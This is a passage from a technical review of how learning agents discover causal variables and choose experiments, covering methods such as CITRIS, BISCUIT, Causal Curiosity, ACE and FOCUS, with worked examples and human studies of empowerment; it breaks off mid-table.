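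The definition gives surprising results when intuition offers no guidance. An urn contains red and blue balls, and a player can swap a ball for one of the other colour, or add or remove a red ball. A swap changes the numbers of red and blue balls but not the total, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the number of red balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, red would cause blue, even though swapping works the same way in both games. Whether a swap is an intervention on blue therefore depends on what else the player can do. The robot with the books and the robot with the gripper differ in the same way as these two games.

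This makes causal direction depend on the set of actions as well as the system, which suits an agent that knows its own skills. But somebody still has to decide which actions are elementary. Jørgensen and colleagues also object to the requirement that every variable have its own action. A doctor may be able to change who gets a treatment but not how the treatment works or how ill people are to begin with. The doctor's model is useful because those two mechanisms stay fixed, yet its graph doesn't meet the definition.

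### Right variables, wrong predictions

Theorems about hidden variables give the conditions under which an agent can recover them. Jørgensen and colleagues show that an agent can recover them perfectly and still be wrong about its next action. In their example, A causes B, each has variance 1, and their covariance is 1/2. The agent sees only linear mixtures of A and B.

| Data | Mean of A | Mean of B | Covariance |
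|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3, tried later | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Actions 1 and 2 are perfect interventions on A and B, so the theorem of Squires and colleagues applies, and the first three rows are enough to recover both variables and the arrow. The agent then tries action 3, which changes A exactly as action 1 did, and B still depends on A. Action 3 therefore counts as the same intervention as action 1 under both the perfect-only rule and the rule without D2. The model predicts a mean of 1/2 for B, but the correct value is 1.

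The theorem doesn't cover action 3, because it makes assumptions only about the actions that produced the data. Correct predictions need assumptions about every action the agent might take. If all these actions are single-node interventions, every version of the variables that the theorem allows gives valid predictions under the rule without D2. For linear mixtures, these versions differ only in the order and scale of the variables. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues for nonlinear mixing allows more versions, such as the logarithm of a distance instead of the distance, and these also give valid predictions under the same condition. None of these versions is the true one, and do(variable = 3) means bringing the learned variable to 3.

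Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a causal representation as any set of variables that has a valid model under a stated interpretation. Many sets qualify, including useless ones. For example, a single variable that always equals 0 qualifies because no action can change its value. An agent needs further criteria, such as that its actions can carry out the interventions in the model, or that the variables keep most of the information in the data.

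Validity can also disappear when someone simplifies a model. Suppose a dial has settings 1 to 4, and a simpler model describes them with two binary digits, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. This is a proper abstraction by Beckers and Halpern's definition. Left alone, the dial is equally likely to show any setting, so the digits look random and independent. Turning the dial to 1 sets both digits to 0. Under the rule without D2, this counts as do(second digit = 0), even though that intervention should leave the first digit random.

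A coarse model can also be valid when a more detailed one is not. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent causes that add up to produce X3, and some actions set both causes at once. Those actions refute the detailed model under the same rule. A model that contains only the sum X1 + X2 and its effect X3 is valid, because every action sets just one of its variables. Beckers and Halpern's definition doesn't allow this simplification, since setting X1 alone doesn't determine the sum. An agent may therefore have a reason besides saving memory to prefer coarse variables.

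Abstraction can't replace an interpretation either, because it only translates interventions in a detailed model into interventions in a simpler one. Something still has to establish which real actions are interventions in the detailed model, and an even more detailed model would raise the same question. Jørgensen and colleagues allow an exception for artificial neural networks, where the wiring is the causal graph and setting a neuron's activation is an unambiguous intervention. Making a language model more honest is not an unambiguous intervention, because different training methods could all be described as doing it while also changing different things.

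### Two plans for a learning agent

In Cohen's approach, a robot learns its variables and skills together, preferring skills that break one mechanism at a time. If the robot's sleeve knocks over domino 3 while it removes domino 2, the action is still a map from states to states, so the robot can include it in an accurate model. But the action breaks more than one mechanism, which gives the robot a reason to practise. In Jørgensen and colleagues' approach, the robot first commits to an interpretation, then searches for variables whose model its actions don't refute. Under the rule without D2, the clumsy removal counts as an intervention on domino 2 and refutes the robot's chain model.

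Their theorem shows a risk in practice. If a robot discards every attempt in which domino 3 moved, because those were not clean removals, it will find that clean removals never move domino 3, just as Sofia did. Cohen's definition guards against this if the robot applies it strictly, because the action is the policy itself, whatever happens when it runs, and the two equations have to hold for every run, including those in which the sleeve gets in the way.

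Pairing each policy with one action in the model is an interpretation, fixed before the results come in. A new policy has no matching action, so the robot can't predict its effects until it decides which action the policy represents. The robot can, however, use the model to predict the effects of untried sequences of familiar policies, such as removing domino 2 and then selecting domino 3 for a push to the left, and those predictions can be wrong. If one is, the robot can't tell from that alone whether the error is in the model or the pairing. Further experiments that run each policy on its own could narrow that down.

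## How can an agent's own actions reveal the variables?

Cohen proposed that a robot learn its variables and skills together, but gave no algorithm. Several methods do use an agent's behaviour to find variables. They differ in what they treat as a variable and in what a person must still provide: a set of ready-made skills, a record of what each action changed, or even the variables themselves.

### Features that one policy can change alone

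*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) treats a variable as something that a policy can change while leaving everything else nearly as it was. This is close to the idea of a surgical intervention. The agent trains an autoencoder and pairs each number in its compressed code, called a feature, with a separate policy. The policy earns a reward for changing its feature selectively:

selectivity of feature k = average of (size of the change in feature k ÷ total size of the changes in all features)

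In the earlier example of the lamp and the blind, turning up the lamp by 1 changes Z1 by 1 and leaves Z2 unchanged, so the selectivity is 1. If the features are the rotated variables, the same action changes both by 0.71, and the selectivity is 0.5. The agent could not distinguish these two descriptions using passive images, but the true one gives a higher reward. During training, the agent adjusts the features and policies together to raise selectivity, while the autoencoder learns to rebuild the images.

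In the simplest test, the agent saw a small square on a 12-by-12-pixel grid and could move it up, down, left or right. It learned features that tracked the square's horizontal and vertical positions, which an ordinary autoencoder did not separate. In another test, with two handwritten digits and eight actions, the agent recovered all four coordinates using the selectivity reward alone. A third test, in a maze, added an action that moved the agent diagonally. The agent treated this action as a combination of "down" and "left" instead of learning a new variable for it.

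These tests were easy because nearly every action already moved one coordinate by one step. The policies only had to pick the right action, whereas a robot would have to learn a whole skill. The experimenters had also fixed the number of features, and each world always contained the same objects. If the number of objects varies, it is unclear how a feature could always refer to the position of the same cup.

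Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) kept the same definition in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) write in *From Pixels to Factors* that the 2018 method had limited success in matching its features to the true coordinates, even on a two-dimensional grid. Their own method compares each action with doing nothing.

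They illustrate the idea with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. Suppose the lamp is off and has a 1% chance of coming on by itself in the next second, but a 99% chance if the agent presses the power switch. An image of a lit lamp is then 99 times as likely after pressing the switch as after doing nothing. This ratio is the same for every colour, because the power switch doesn't affect the colour. The effect of the camera cancels too, as in the proof by Buchholz and colleagues. A classifier that learns to distinguish the two cases therefore only has to detect whether the lamp is on.

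The method gives each learned variable a small network that scores how plausible its next value is after each action, and adds up the scores. It trains these networks on three tasks:

1. Pick out the real next image from a batch of images.
2. Work out which action led from one image to the next.
3. Distinguish the results of each action from the results of doing nothing.

A theorem guarantees that the method recovers the variables, up to their order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale, if each variable has an action that affects it in some situation. The theorem also assumes that training ends with a sparse solution, in which each action affects at most one learned variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the third task encourages sparse solutions, but they don't prove it.

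The same action may affect different variables in different situations. In the grid world FourRooms, moving forward changes the agent's horizontal position if it faces east and its vertical position if it faces north. The method did better than three older ones in FourRooms, in a taxi game, and in DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door. In DoorKey, the hardest of these, the learned variables matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.57. R² is the share of a variable's variation that another quantity can predict, so 1 would be perfect. Without the third task, the average was still 0.51, a drop smaller than the variation of about 0.08 between runs. The comparison with doing nothing, which is the method's main idea, may therefore have contributed little to the result in DoorKey. Without the first task, the average fell to 0.20.

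### Variables that always change together

An agent may be unable to separate two variables if each of its actions changes both or neither. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) proves this for sequences of images and gives the example of a ball moving in two dimensions. If the ball's motion is Gaussian and interventions always change both coordinates, any two perpendicular axes may describe it equally well.

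CITRIS learns from video and a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step, but not their new values. The method encodes each image as a list of numbers and learns to assign each number to one of the recorded variables or to a leftover group. It predicts each variable's numbers using only the previous image and that variable's intervention record. If it assigns the lamp's brightness to the blind, it will fail to predict the jumps in brightness when someone changes only the lamp. This makes the video less probable under the model, so training discourages such assignments.

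CITRIS recovers only the part of a variable that interventions affect. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same position in the other box. A person might describe the ball's location with a single variable, but CITRIS assigns only which box the ball is in to that variable and puts its position within the box in the leftover group.

Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on computer-generated videos of a teapot, in which the variables included its position, its rotation and the colour of the light. CITRIS had an average R² of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for the best alternative. Trained on five object shapes, it scored 0.94 on two shapes it had never seen. But someone must already know what the variables are to record which ones changed. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) also reports that CITRIS failed to recover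 the true factors of a real light tunnel.

*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for this record. It learns from only the images and a description of what the agent did, such as where it moved its arm. This requires assuming that each variable has just two mechanisms, one for when the agent interacts with it and one for when it doesn't. The table shows why this assumption helps, using a lamp and a blind whose means are 0 when left alone and 1 when the agent touches them.

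| The agent touches | Mean of Z1 (lamp) | Mean of Z2 (blind) | Mean of (Z1 − Z2)/√2 | Mean of (Z1 + Z2)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| the blind | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each true variable has two possible means, but each rotated variable has three. A model that allows only a yes-or-no interaction with each variable therefore fits the true pair but not the rotated one. The theorem also requires the effects of interactions to vary enough. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, these effects must depend on the previous state, in a different way for each variable.

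The agent doesn't need a separate action for each variable. With *n* different actions, each variable has a pattern of *n* yes-or-no values showing which actions directly affect it. No pattern may be all yes or all no, and no two may be identical or exact opposites, since opposites carry the same information. That leaves 2^(n−1) − 1 patterns, so four actions are enough for up to seven variables and five for up to 15. In simulations, BISCUIT recovered six variables from four kinds of action and nine from five. The agent may need more actions if an action directly affects different variables in different situations.

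BISCUIT applies the assumption with two sets of networks. One computes whether an action affects each learned variable in the current state. The other predicts the variable's next value from that yes-or-no result and the current state, without any other information about the action.

In a simulation of a three-fingered robot handling a cube, BISCUIT reached an average R² of 0.97, while the best of three other methods reached 0.32. It did so even though a collision's effect on the cube depends on the speed and direction of the fingers, which a yes-or-no answer can't represent. Lippe and colleagues scored the cube's position, rotation and velocity as a single variable because the same touches affected all three.

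In a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, BISCUIT scored 0.96 and the best alternative scored 0.63. BISCUIT could not fully separate the positions of an egg and a plate, probably because the agent could hold only one of them at a time and they could not occupy the same place. It separated most other objects well enough to generate an image of a raw egg with the stove on, which never happens in the simulator because the egg cooks as soon as the stove comes on.

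Other researchers have since tried to learn a representation of the action itself. In *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, Alimisis and Diou (2025) use a network to encode the images before and after an action, then subtract one code from the other. They train the network so that similar actions, such as opening a door and opening a box, give similar differences, and so that each action changes only a few features. The differences for opposite actions, such as opening and closing, pointed in opposite directions, even without labels marking them as opposites. A person still had to label each pair of images with the action.

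### Properties that no action changes

An agent may need to know about things it cannot control. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) found that the method of Thomas and colleagues left out obstacles that the agent couldn't move, and added a second network to represent them. Similarly, the method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues did not recover the door's vertical coordinate in DoorKey, because the door stays in the same place throughout an episode. The agent still has to know where the door is to open it.

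In *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020), the variables are properties that the agent cannot change, such as the mass of a block or the friction of a floor. These stay constant within one environment but differ between environments. The agent looks for a behaviour whose outcome depends on only one of them. For example, how far a block moves when pushed depends on its mass, its shape and the friction, but whether it rises when the agent grasps and lifts it depends only on its mass.

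The agent has no list of properties, so it uses the simplicity of the outcomes as a clue. If the causes are independent, an outcome with more causes should generally take more information to describe. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Try many sequences of actions, running each one in every training environment.
2. Reward a sequence if a model with two clusters gives a short description of its outcomes.
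3. Use the best sequence to sort the environments into two groups, such as those with light blocks and those with heavy ones.
4. Repeat the search within each group to find the next property.

The definition also requires a minimum distance between the clusters. Otherwise the agent could succeed by doing nothing, since identical outcomes are easy to describe. Searching within each group is similar to how a scientist holds one property constant while studying another.

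The agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight, using about 2.5 times less data than conventional planners trained with supervision. They needed a collection of environments they could reset at will, and the method reduces each property to two values, such as light and heavy. A behaviour with simple outcomes may also depend on a combination of properties. If both mass and gravity varied between environments, lifting would sort the blocks by weight, the product of the two. An agent that treated weight as a basic property would make wrong predictions about anything that depends on mass alone, much like the doctors who measured only total cholesterol.

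### From watching to acting

Someone who sees a broom fall against a switch and a light come on can infer that pressing the switch by hand would also turn it on. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) divides this ability into two problems. The agent must learn a causal relation by watching, then find a sequence of its own movements that would use it.

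Lansdell trained a network with memory on a very large number of short trials. The causal structure changed from trial to trial, so the network had to learn to work it out each time. In one task, three blurred, flashing pixels were causally linked in either a chain or a fork. The network learned to identify the structure within a few thousand trials if it could intervene or see which pixels something else had disturbed. It took about 50,000 trials if the disturbances were invisible, and could not succeed if there were none.

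The main test was an escape room on a 5-by-5 grid with three buttons, one of which opened a door. For 20 steps, the agent watched an object bounce between the buttons. It then had 10 steps, too few to try every button, to move a different object to the right button and on to the open door. After about 200,000 trials, it succeeded most of the time. Copying the first object would not have worked, because that object bounced at random and could move diagonally, which the agent could not do.

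This is transfer from watching to acting, but it may be narrow. The bouncing object turned red when it reached the button that opened the door, so the agent could have passed the test by learning to go wherever the object had turned red. The network also doesn't produce a list of variables or interventions that one could check or use in another task.

### Variables for planning

An agent may not need the true factors to make plans. A robot with a set of skills only has to know when each skill can run and what will be true afterwards. For example, "grasp the cup" followed by "put the cup in the cupboard" is a sound plan if the first skill always ends in a situation where the second can begin. The robot therefore needs variables for whether it is holding the cup and whether the cupboard is open, but not for the colour of the cup.

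Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) showed that an agent's skills determine the right abstract representation for planning when that representation is made of symbols, the yes-or-no variables that planning programs use. Adding a new skill requires a new representation. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) builds on this result with an agent that alternates between using its skills to define symbols and using those symbols to find more abstract skills.

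A representation can be good for planning and still fail by the standards of CITRIS or BISCUIT, which aim to recover the true factors. Suppose a robot can move a cup and a plate only by carrying a tray that holds both. Its actions will never reveal the two positions separately, but it needs only the tray's position to plan. Similarly, an agent with only one drug would need only total cholesterol. With this approach, the agent may still be surprised when it gets a second drug or learns to pick up the cup by itself, but it will know that a new skill is a reason to rebuild its variables.

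Early work assumed that the agent already had its skills. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) took skills from a robotic system that sets its own goals and used a 2018 procedure by Konidaris and colleagues to turn them into symbols. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) instead learned skills from known symbols. By 2025, *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* was learning both skills and symbols from raw demonstrations, though these require someone who can already do the task.

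*CausGround* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to choose the variables. The model describes each scene as a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The agent then compares attempts at an action under different conditions. It keeps the conditions that consistently separate successes from failures, and the changes that consistently follow success. For instance, it can learn that putting something in a fridge requires the fridge to be open. It plans by working backwards from the goal through these conditions.

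This raised the average success rate from 24.9% to 53.3% in VirtualHome, a simulated household, and from 43.0% to 57.0% in the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa when the agent could revise its plan along the way. The gains were less consistent when it had to plan everything in advance. One of the language models, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 27.9% of the RoboCasa tasks with or without the method. The agent also can't learn a condition that never appears in the language model's output.

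### Learning the arrows when the variables are known

In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) also give the agent its variables, but ask it to learn a full causal graph and its mechanisms from images. In their main example, a person names seven variables describing a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light, labels the training images with their values, and specifies which variables the agent may set and to what values.

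Even with the right variables and arrows, an agent can make wrong predictions if it misreads the images. Suppose a domino's tilt affects a second quantity, which is always twice the tilt in degrees, but the agent reads every tilt as 80% of its true value. When the tilt is 20, the agent will read it as 16, see that the second quantity is 40, and conclude that the second is 2.5 times the first. If it then predicts the result of setting the tilt to 20, it will get 50 instead of 40.

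The method corrects such errors before it learns the graph:

1. Train a network to read the variables from labelled images, then freeze it.
2. Set each variable in turn to known values, and fit a curve that converts the network's readings into those values. The curve always rises, so the agent can reverse it later to generate images, and a penalty limits how much it changes the readings of passive images.
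3. Use patterns of independence in the passive images to find which variables are linked.
4. Intervene on the variable with the most undecided arrows. If domino 3 responds when the agent sets domino 2, but domino 2 does not respond when the agent sets domino 3, draw the arrow from 2 to 3.
5. Fit a mechanism for each variable from its parents, leaving out the data in which the agent set that variable itself.

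In a controlled test with the dominoes, 1,800 extra interventions were enough to recover the true graph. The same number of extra passive images left six arrows undecided, as the theory predicts. Choosing the targets this way required no fewer interventions than going through the variables in turn.

The evidence for the correction is more mixed. It reduced the average error in predicted effects, but only in two out of three runs, and a straight line worked about as well as a curve. Ding and colleagues also retrained the network that reads the images. This reduced the reading error from 12.9 to 11.4 thousandths but doubled the error in predicted effects from 5.0 to 10.0. An agent that judged its variables only by how accurately it could read them would have chosen the version that predicted effects less accurately.

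The full method found the graph without errors in two of eight scenes and made four to nine errors in each of the other six. It did better than two older methods in most scenes, but the method of Brehmer and colleagues, which learns from before-and-after pairs, made fewer errors in two scenes.

Ding and colleagues' agent learns the arrows and mechanisms of a causal model from pixels, but not the variables. It doesn't have to discover what a domino is, or how to tilt one to exactly 20 degrees, because the environment sets the variable and confirms its value. BISCUIT has to find the variables, but it assumes they don't affect each other within a single time step, so the order of events gives the direction of every arrow once the variables are found.

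### Parts of the world that the agent never touches

All these methods need data in which the variables change, and researchers usually make sure they do. In the teapot videos, each variable had a 10% chance of an intervention at every step. In BISCUIT's kitchen, the agent chose at random from a list of valid actions, such as opening the microwave, and the learner received the object's location in the image. The agent therefore already had a skill for every object, though it did not know the variables.

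A robot that starts with motor commands will find it much harder to discover the variables. If opening a cupboard takes ten correct movements in a row and the robot picks each one at random from four options, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, its actions won't show that the cupboard is any different from the wall.

The selectivity reward does little to help. A robot can already get the highest possible score by moving only its own hand, because the hand's position changes and nothing else does. A cupboard that never opens doesn't vary in the images, so the autoencoder can reconstruct them without a feature for it, and without that feature no policy earns a reward for opening it. *Independently Controllable Factors* suggests that an agent should seek out objects it doesn't yet know how to control, as people do when they choose what to play with, but its experiments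 don't test this.

Learning in stages could make the search easier. Once a robot has five reliable skills, including opening the cupboard and grasping a cup, it has only 25 two-step sequences to try, and one of them is opening the cupboard and then grasping a cup. The robot would then start to see cups in places where they had never been. By Konidaris's argument, each new skill would also change which variables the robot needs, so it could not settle on a final set while it was still learning to reach new things.

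## How should an agent choose its next experiment?

Even a robot that can open the cupboard and lift the cup has to decide what to try next, because experiments take time and can break the cup. Most research on this choice makes the problem easier than the robot's by assuming that the experimenter already has the right variables and can set any of them without disturbing the others. Under those assumptions, one can calculate how many experiments an agent needs and how useful each one would be.

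### Counting experiments

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of its eight variables affect which others. For any two variables V and W, an experiment that randomises V but not W shows whether V directly affects W. If V doesn't affect W, W may still affect V, but this experiment can't detect that because randomising V cuts it off from its usual causes. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are directly linked, but often not in which direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about the link. In the worst case, every pair therefore needs two experiments, such as one that randomises only V and another that randomises only W or neither.

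Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) proved in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that *n* − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal relations among *n* variables when each experiment can randomise only one variable. With eight variables, for example, seven experiments are enough because they already test all the links to and from the eighth. Choosing each target based on earlier results does not reduce this number in the worst case.

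Randomising several variables at once takes far fewer experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, showed that the number then grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Four experiments are enough for eight variables:

| Experiment | Variables the agent randomises |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
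| 4 | None |

For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomises one but not the other. Experiments 1 to 3 all randomise variable 8, so the agent needs experiment 4 to find out whether anything affects it. With only variables 1 to 7, the agent could skip experiment 4.

| What the agent can do | Experiments needed in the worst case | For *n* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise one variable at a time | *n* − 1 | 7 |
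| Randomise up to *k* at a time, with *k* below *n*/2 | (*n*/*k* − 1) + (*n*/2*k*) log₂ *k* | 5 if *k* = 2 |
| Randomise any number at a time | log₂ *n*, rounded down, plus 1 | 4 |
| Randomise any number, with passive data already collected | log₂ *c*, rounded up | 3 if every pair is linked |

In the last row, *c* is the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair has a direct link of unknown direction. Eberhardt (2012) conjectured this formula in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, and Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) proved it in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data*. If passive data show that the eight variables form a chain, *c* is 2. A single experiment that randomises every second variable then determines the direction of every link.

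All these numbers assume unlimited data in each experiment, no hidden common causes and no feedback loops. They also describe the worst case, and a typical graph can be easier. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies experiments chosen at random, where each variable has probability *p* of being targeted in its own experiment. An algorithm then uses the results to put the variables in causal order. In a random graph with *d* variables, the average number of arrows that run against this order is at most *d*(1 − *p*)²/*p*.

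With *p* = 1/2, that bound is half the number of variables. If half of all pairs are linked, it allows 4 wrong arrows out of about 14 for eight variables, but only 500 out of about 250,000 for a thousand. The share of wrong arrows doesn't shrink like this in sparse graphs. If each variable has five direct links on average, the bound on that share settles at about 13% as the graph grows. An agent with few variables, or with a sparse graph, therefore has the most to gain from choosing its targets carefully. The analysis allows for hidden common causes, but it assumes that the effects of every intervention are large enough to detect and that the algorithm finds the best possible order, which no known fast method guarantees.

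### What a test is worth

An agent with limited time needs to compare individual experiments. The usual measure is *expected information gain*, the amount by which an experiment should reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. If the agent gives its candidate graphs probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

expected information gain = H now − average H after the result

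Suppose the agent has two candidate models, "A causes B" and "B causes A", and thinks they are equally likely. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. It can set A and see whether B changes.

| Test | Probability of the likelier graph afterwards | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect test | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A noisy test that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
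| The noisy test, run twice | 94% if the results agree, 50% if they don't | 0.54 bits | 0.46 bits |

The second noisy test adds only 0.18 bits, because the agent already knows part of what it would reveal.

Cost can change which test the agent should choose. If the noisy test costs 1 unit and the perfect one costs 5, the noisy test gives 0.28 bits per unit and the perfect test only 0.2. If the perfect test cost 3 units, it would give 0.33 bits per unit and be the better choice. But gain per unit is not always the right measure. An agent that needs to be 99% sure has to repeat the noisy test until one answer leads the other by four results, which takes 6.6 tests on average. It should therefore choose the perfect test even at 5 units, because the noisy tests would cost 6.6 units on average.

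The value of a test also depends on which graphs the agent considers possible. Eberhardt gives the example of an agent that knows either A causes B or the two are unconnected. Randomising B is useless here, since A and B will be independent afterwards in both cases, but randomising A shows which graph is true. A test can mislead an agent that doesn't consider the true graph. Suppose a hidden common cause links A and B, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that A causes B or that B causes A. It sets A, sees no response in B, and becomes certain that B causes A.

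Calculating the gain soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible graphs grows rapidly as variables are added, and each graph has many possible mechanisms. Eberhardt notes that entropy-based methods all rely on shortcuts.

### Experimenters that learn from practice

An agent can avoid much of this calculation by learning from experience which experiments tend to be useful. Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) started this line of work with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They trained a network on many small causal systems, and it learned to use the results of interventions without being programmed to reason causally. CORE (2024), by Sauter and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to choose interventions and recover the causal graph.

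Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, give the learner the correct graph and ask it to find the mechanisms. Their main test has five variables. X1 affects X2, both affect X3, and X4 separately affects X5. A small language model chooses the experiments in a repeated cycle:

1. Read a description of the graph, the current error for each mechanism and the latest interventions.
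2. Propose four interventions, such as setting X2 to 1.3.
3. Try each one on a copy of the learner and score it, mainly by how much the copy's error falls.
4. Carry out the best one and update the real learner.
5. Adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to propose the best of the four and less likely to propose the worst.

Cooper and Velasquez train on comparisons between candidate experiments because the size of the reward keeps changing. As the learner improved, the typical gain from an experiment fell about 500-fold, but the ranking of the candidates stayed fairly stable. A standard reinforcement learning method that used the size of the same rewards did barely better than choosing experiments at random.

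After the same number of interventions, ACE had a median total error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian method that picks the intervention with the highest expected information gain and 2.21 for random choice. Of ACE's interventions, 99.8% were on X1 and X2. This makes sense because X2 is almost exactly 2 × X1 + 1 when left alone, so passive data show little about what each contributes to X3. Setting X2 breaks that link. X4 and X5 still vary on their own, so the learner can study them without intervening.

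The comparison covers only five runs of ACE and three of the Bayesian method. It also counts only the interventions ACE carried out in step 4, although step 3 uses real results from the environment for all four candidates, while the Bayesian method has to simulate its candidates' results. ACE's access to real results can't explain the whole difference, because random proposals with the same look-ahead scored 2.10. In a system with 30 variables, ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95, against about 5.8 for three simple strategies. But its error at the end of training averaged 4.13 and varied widely over three runs, so an agent would also need to know when to stop.

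Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, address exactly that problem. Their method extends the idea of waiting for a lead of four results to whole causal models. The user chooses a tolerance for the strength of each arrow and an acceptable probability of error, δ. After each sample, the method does the following:

1. Find the model that best fits all the data so far.
2. Find its closest rival, which is the model hardest to tell apart from it among those with a different graph or with an arrow whose strength differs by at least the tolerance.
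3. Favour the experiments that best separate the two, while still trying every experiment now and then.
4. Stop once the evidence against even the closest rival passes a threshold.

Xu and Zhang prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the graph is then right and every strength is within the tolerance. For small δ, the number of samples grows in proportion to log(1/δ), so reducing the risk of error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the number of samples. They also prove that the agent only needs to set a variable to its highest or lowest permitted value, because in the linear systems they study, a larger intervention produces a larger response without adding noise. With six variables, the agent therefore has 13 options, two for each variable plus passive observation.

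In simulations with five to seven variables, the method was slightly slower than the other methods at first and then overtook them. The graph was often right well before the strengths had settled, so an agent that stopped as soon as its graph looked stable could still make poor predictions. The guarantee requires linear mechanisms, Gaussian noise and known limits on the strengths and the noise. The exact calculations also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

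### Learning to experiment from other people's records

An agent may not need to practise choosing experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a network only to imitate records of an expert's actions. In each record, the expert intervened on each of the five variables in a new system, then used what it had learned to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

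In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the network systems in which D was the main way to influence E, and had it try to maximise E. The network ran its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

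This is consistent with the proofs that passive data leave some causal directions undecided. The network learned from the records to change each variable, watch what happens, and then act on the results. It learned the facts about the new system from its own interventions, so the result holds only if the agent can intervene in that system. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that observation alone was not enough.

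A second test had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any one system, and the network received a cue indicating which five. It learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and leave the others alone, even for combinations that had never appeared in the records. But the network can only experiment as well as the expert it copies, and this expert intervened on all five relevant variables when four are enough even in the worst case. The training records were also practically unlimited, and all came from experts who explored thoroughly before pursuing a goal, which is not true of most records of human activity.

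### Control as a guide

Expected information gain requires a list of candidate models, which an infant or a newly built robot may not have. *Empowerment*, which Daniel Polani and colleagues introduced in 2005, requires only actions and their observed outcomes. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next. A dial that reliably sets a lamp to one of eight brightness levels gives 3 bits of empowerment, and an ordinary switch gives 1. A dial that produces a random level at each turn gives none, however varied the results.

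*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) argues that seeking empowerment leads an agent to causal relations, because these let it change one thing by changing another. By contrast, the paper says, an agent that seeks information can get stuck watching static on a television because every frame is new. That objection applies to rewards for novelty or surprise, but not to expected information gain as defined above. If every candidate model makes the same predictions about the static, watching it has an expected information gain of zero.

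The two measures also reward different behaviour. Once an agent fully understands the dial, turning it again has no expected information gain, but the dial still provides 3 bits of empowerment. Setting A and finding that B does not respond may show which way a causal arrow points, even though it gives the agent no control over B. Empowerment could therefore help an agent decide which parts of the world to study, and expected information gain could help it choose the next test.

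Yiu and colleagues tested whether people look for controllable effects. In their first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines. Each machine took in a star through a slot and turned it into another star. One always produced a star of the same size, another produced a size that matched the slot, and the third produced random sizes. The participants then had to make new things.

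| Task or choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Used the correct new slot to make an extra-small star (chance: 33%) | 46% | 81% |
| Used a suitable slot to make hats of a given size | 56% | 87% |
| Would keep the machine with matching sizes for work | 49% | 75% |
| Would keep the machine with matching sizes for play | 31% | 59% |

In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults chose which slots to try on two machines. On one machine, the slot controlled the star's size while brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot controlled brightness while size varied at random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults picked the correct slot, compared with 13% expected by chance. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size.

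These results show that even young children can distinguish an effect they control from one that varies by chance. They are weaker evidence that people seek control for its own sake, because most of the tasks required a particular result, and a controllable machine is the right choice for that. When the children only had to choose a machine to play with, they chose all three almost equally often.

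### When nobody supplies the variables or the interventions

Almost all these methods start with information that a robot with a camera would lack.

| Method | Are the variables given? | Are clean interventions given? | What the agent still has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
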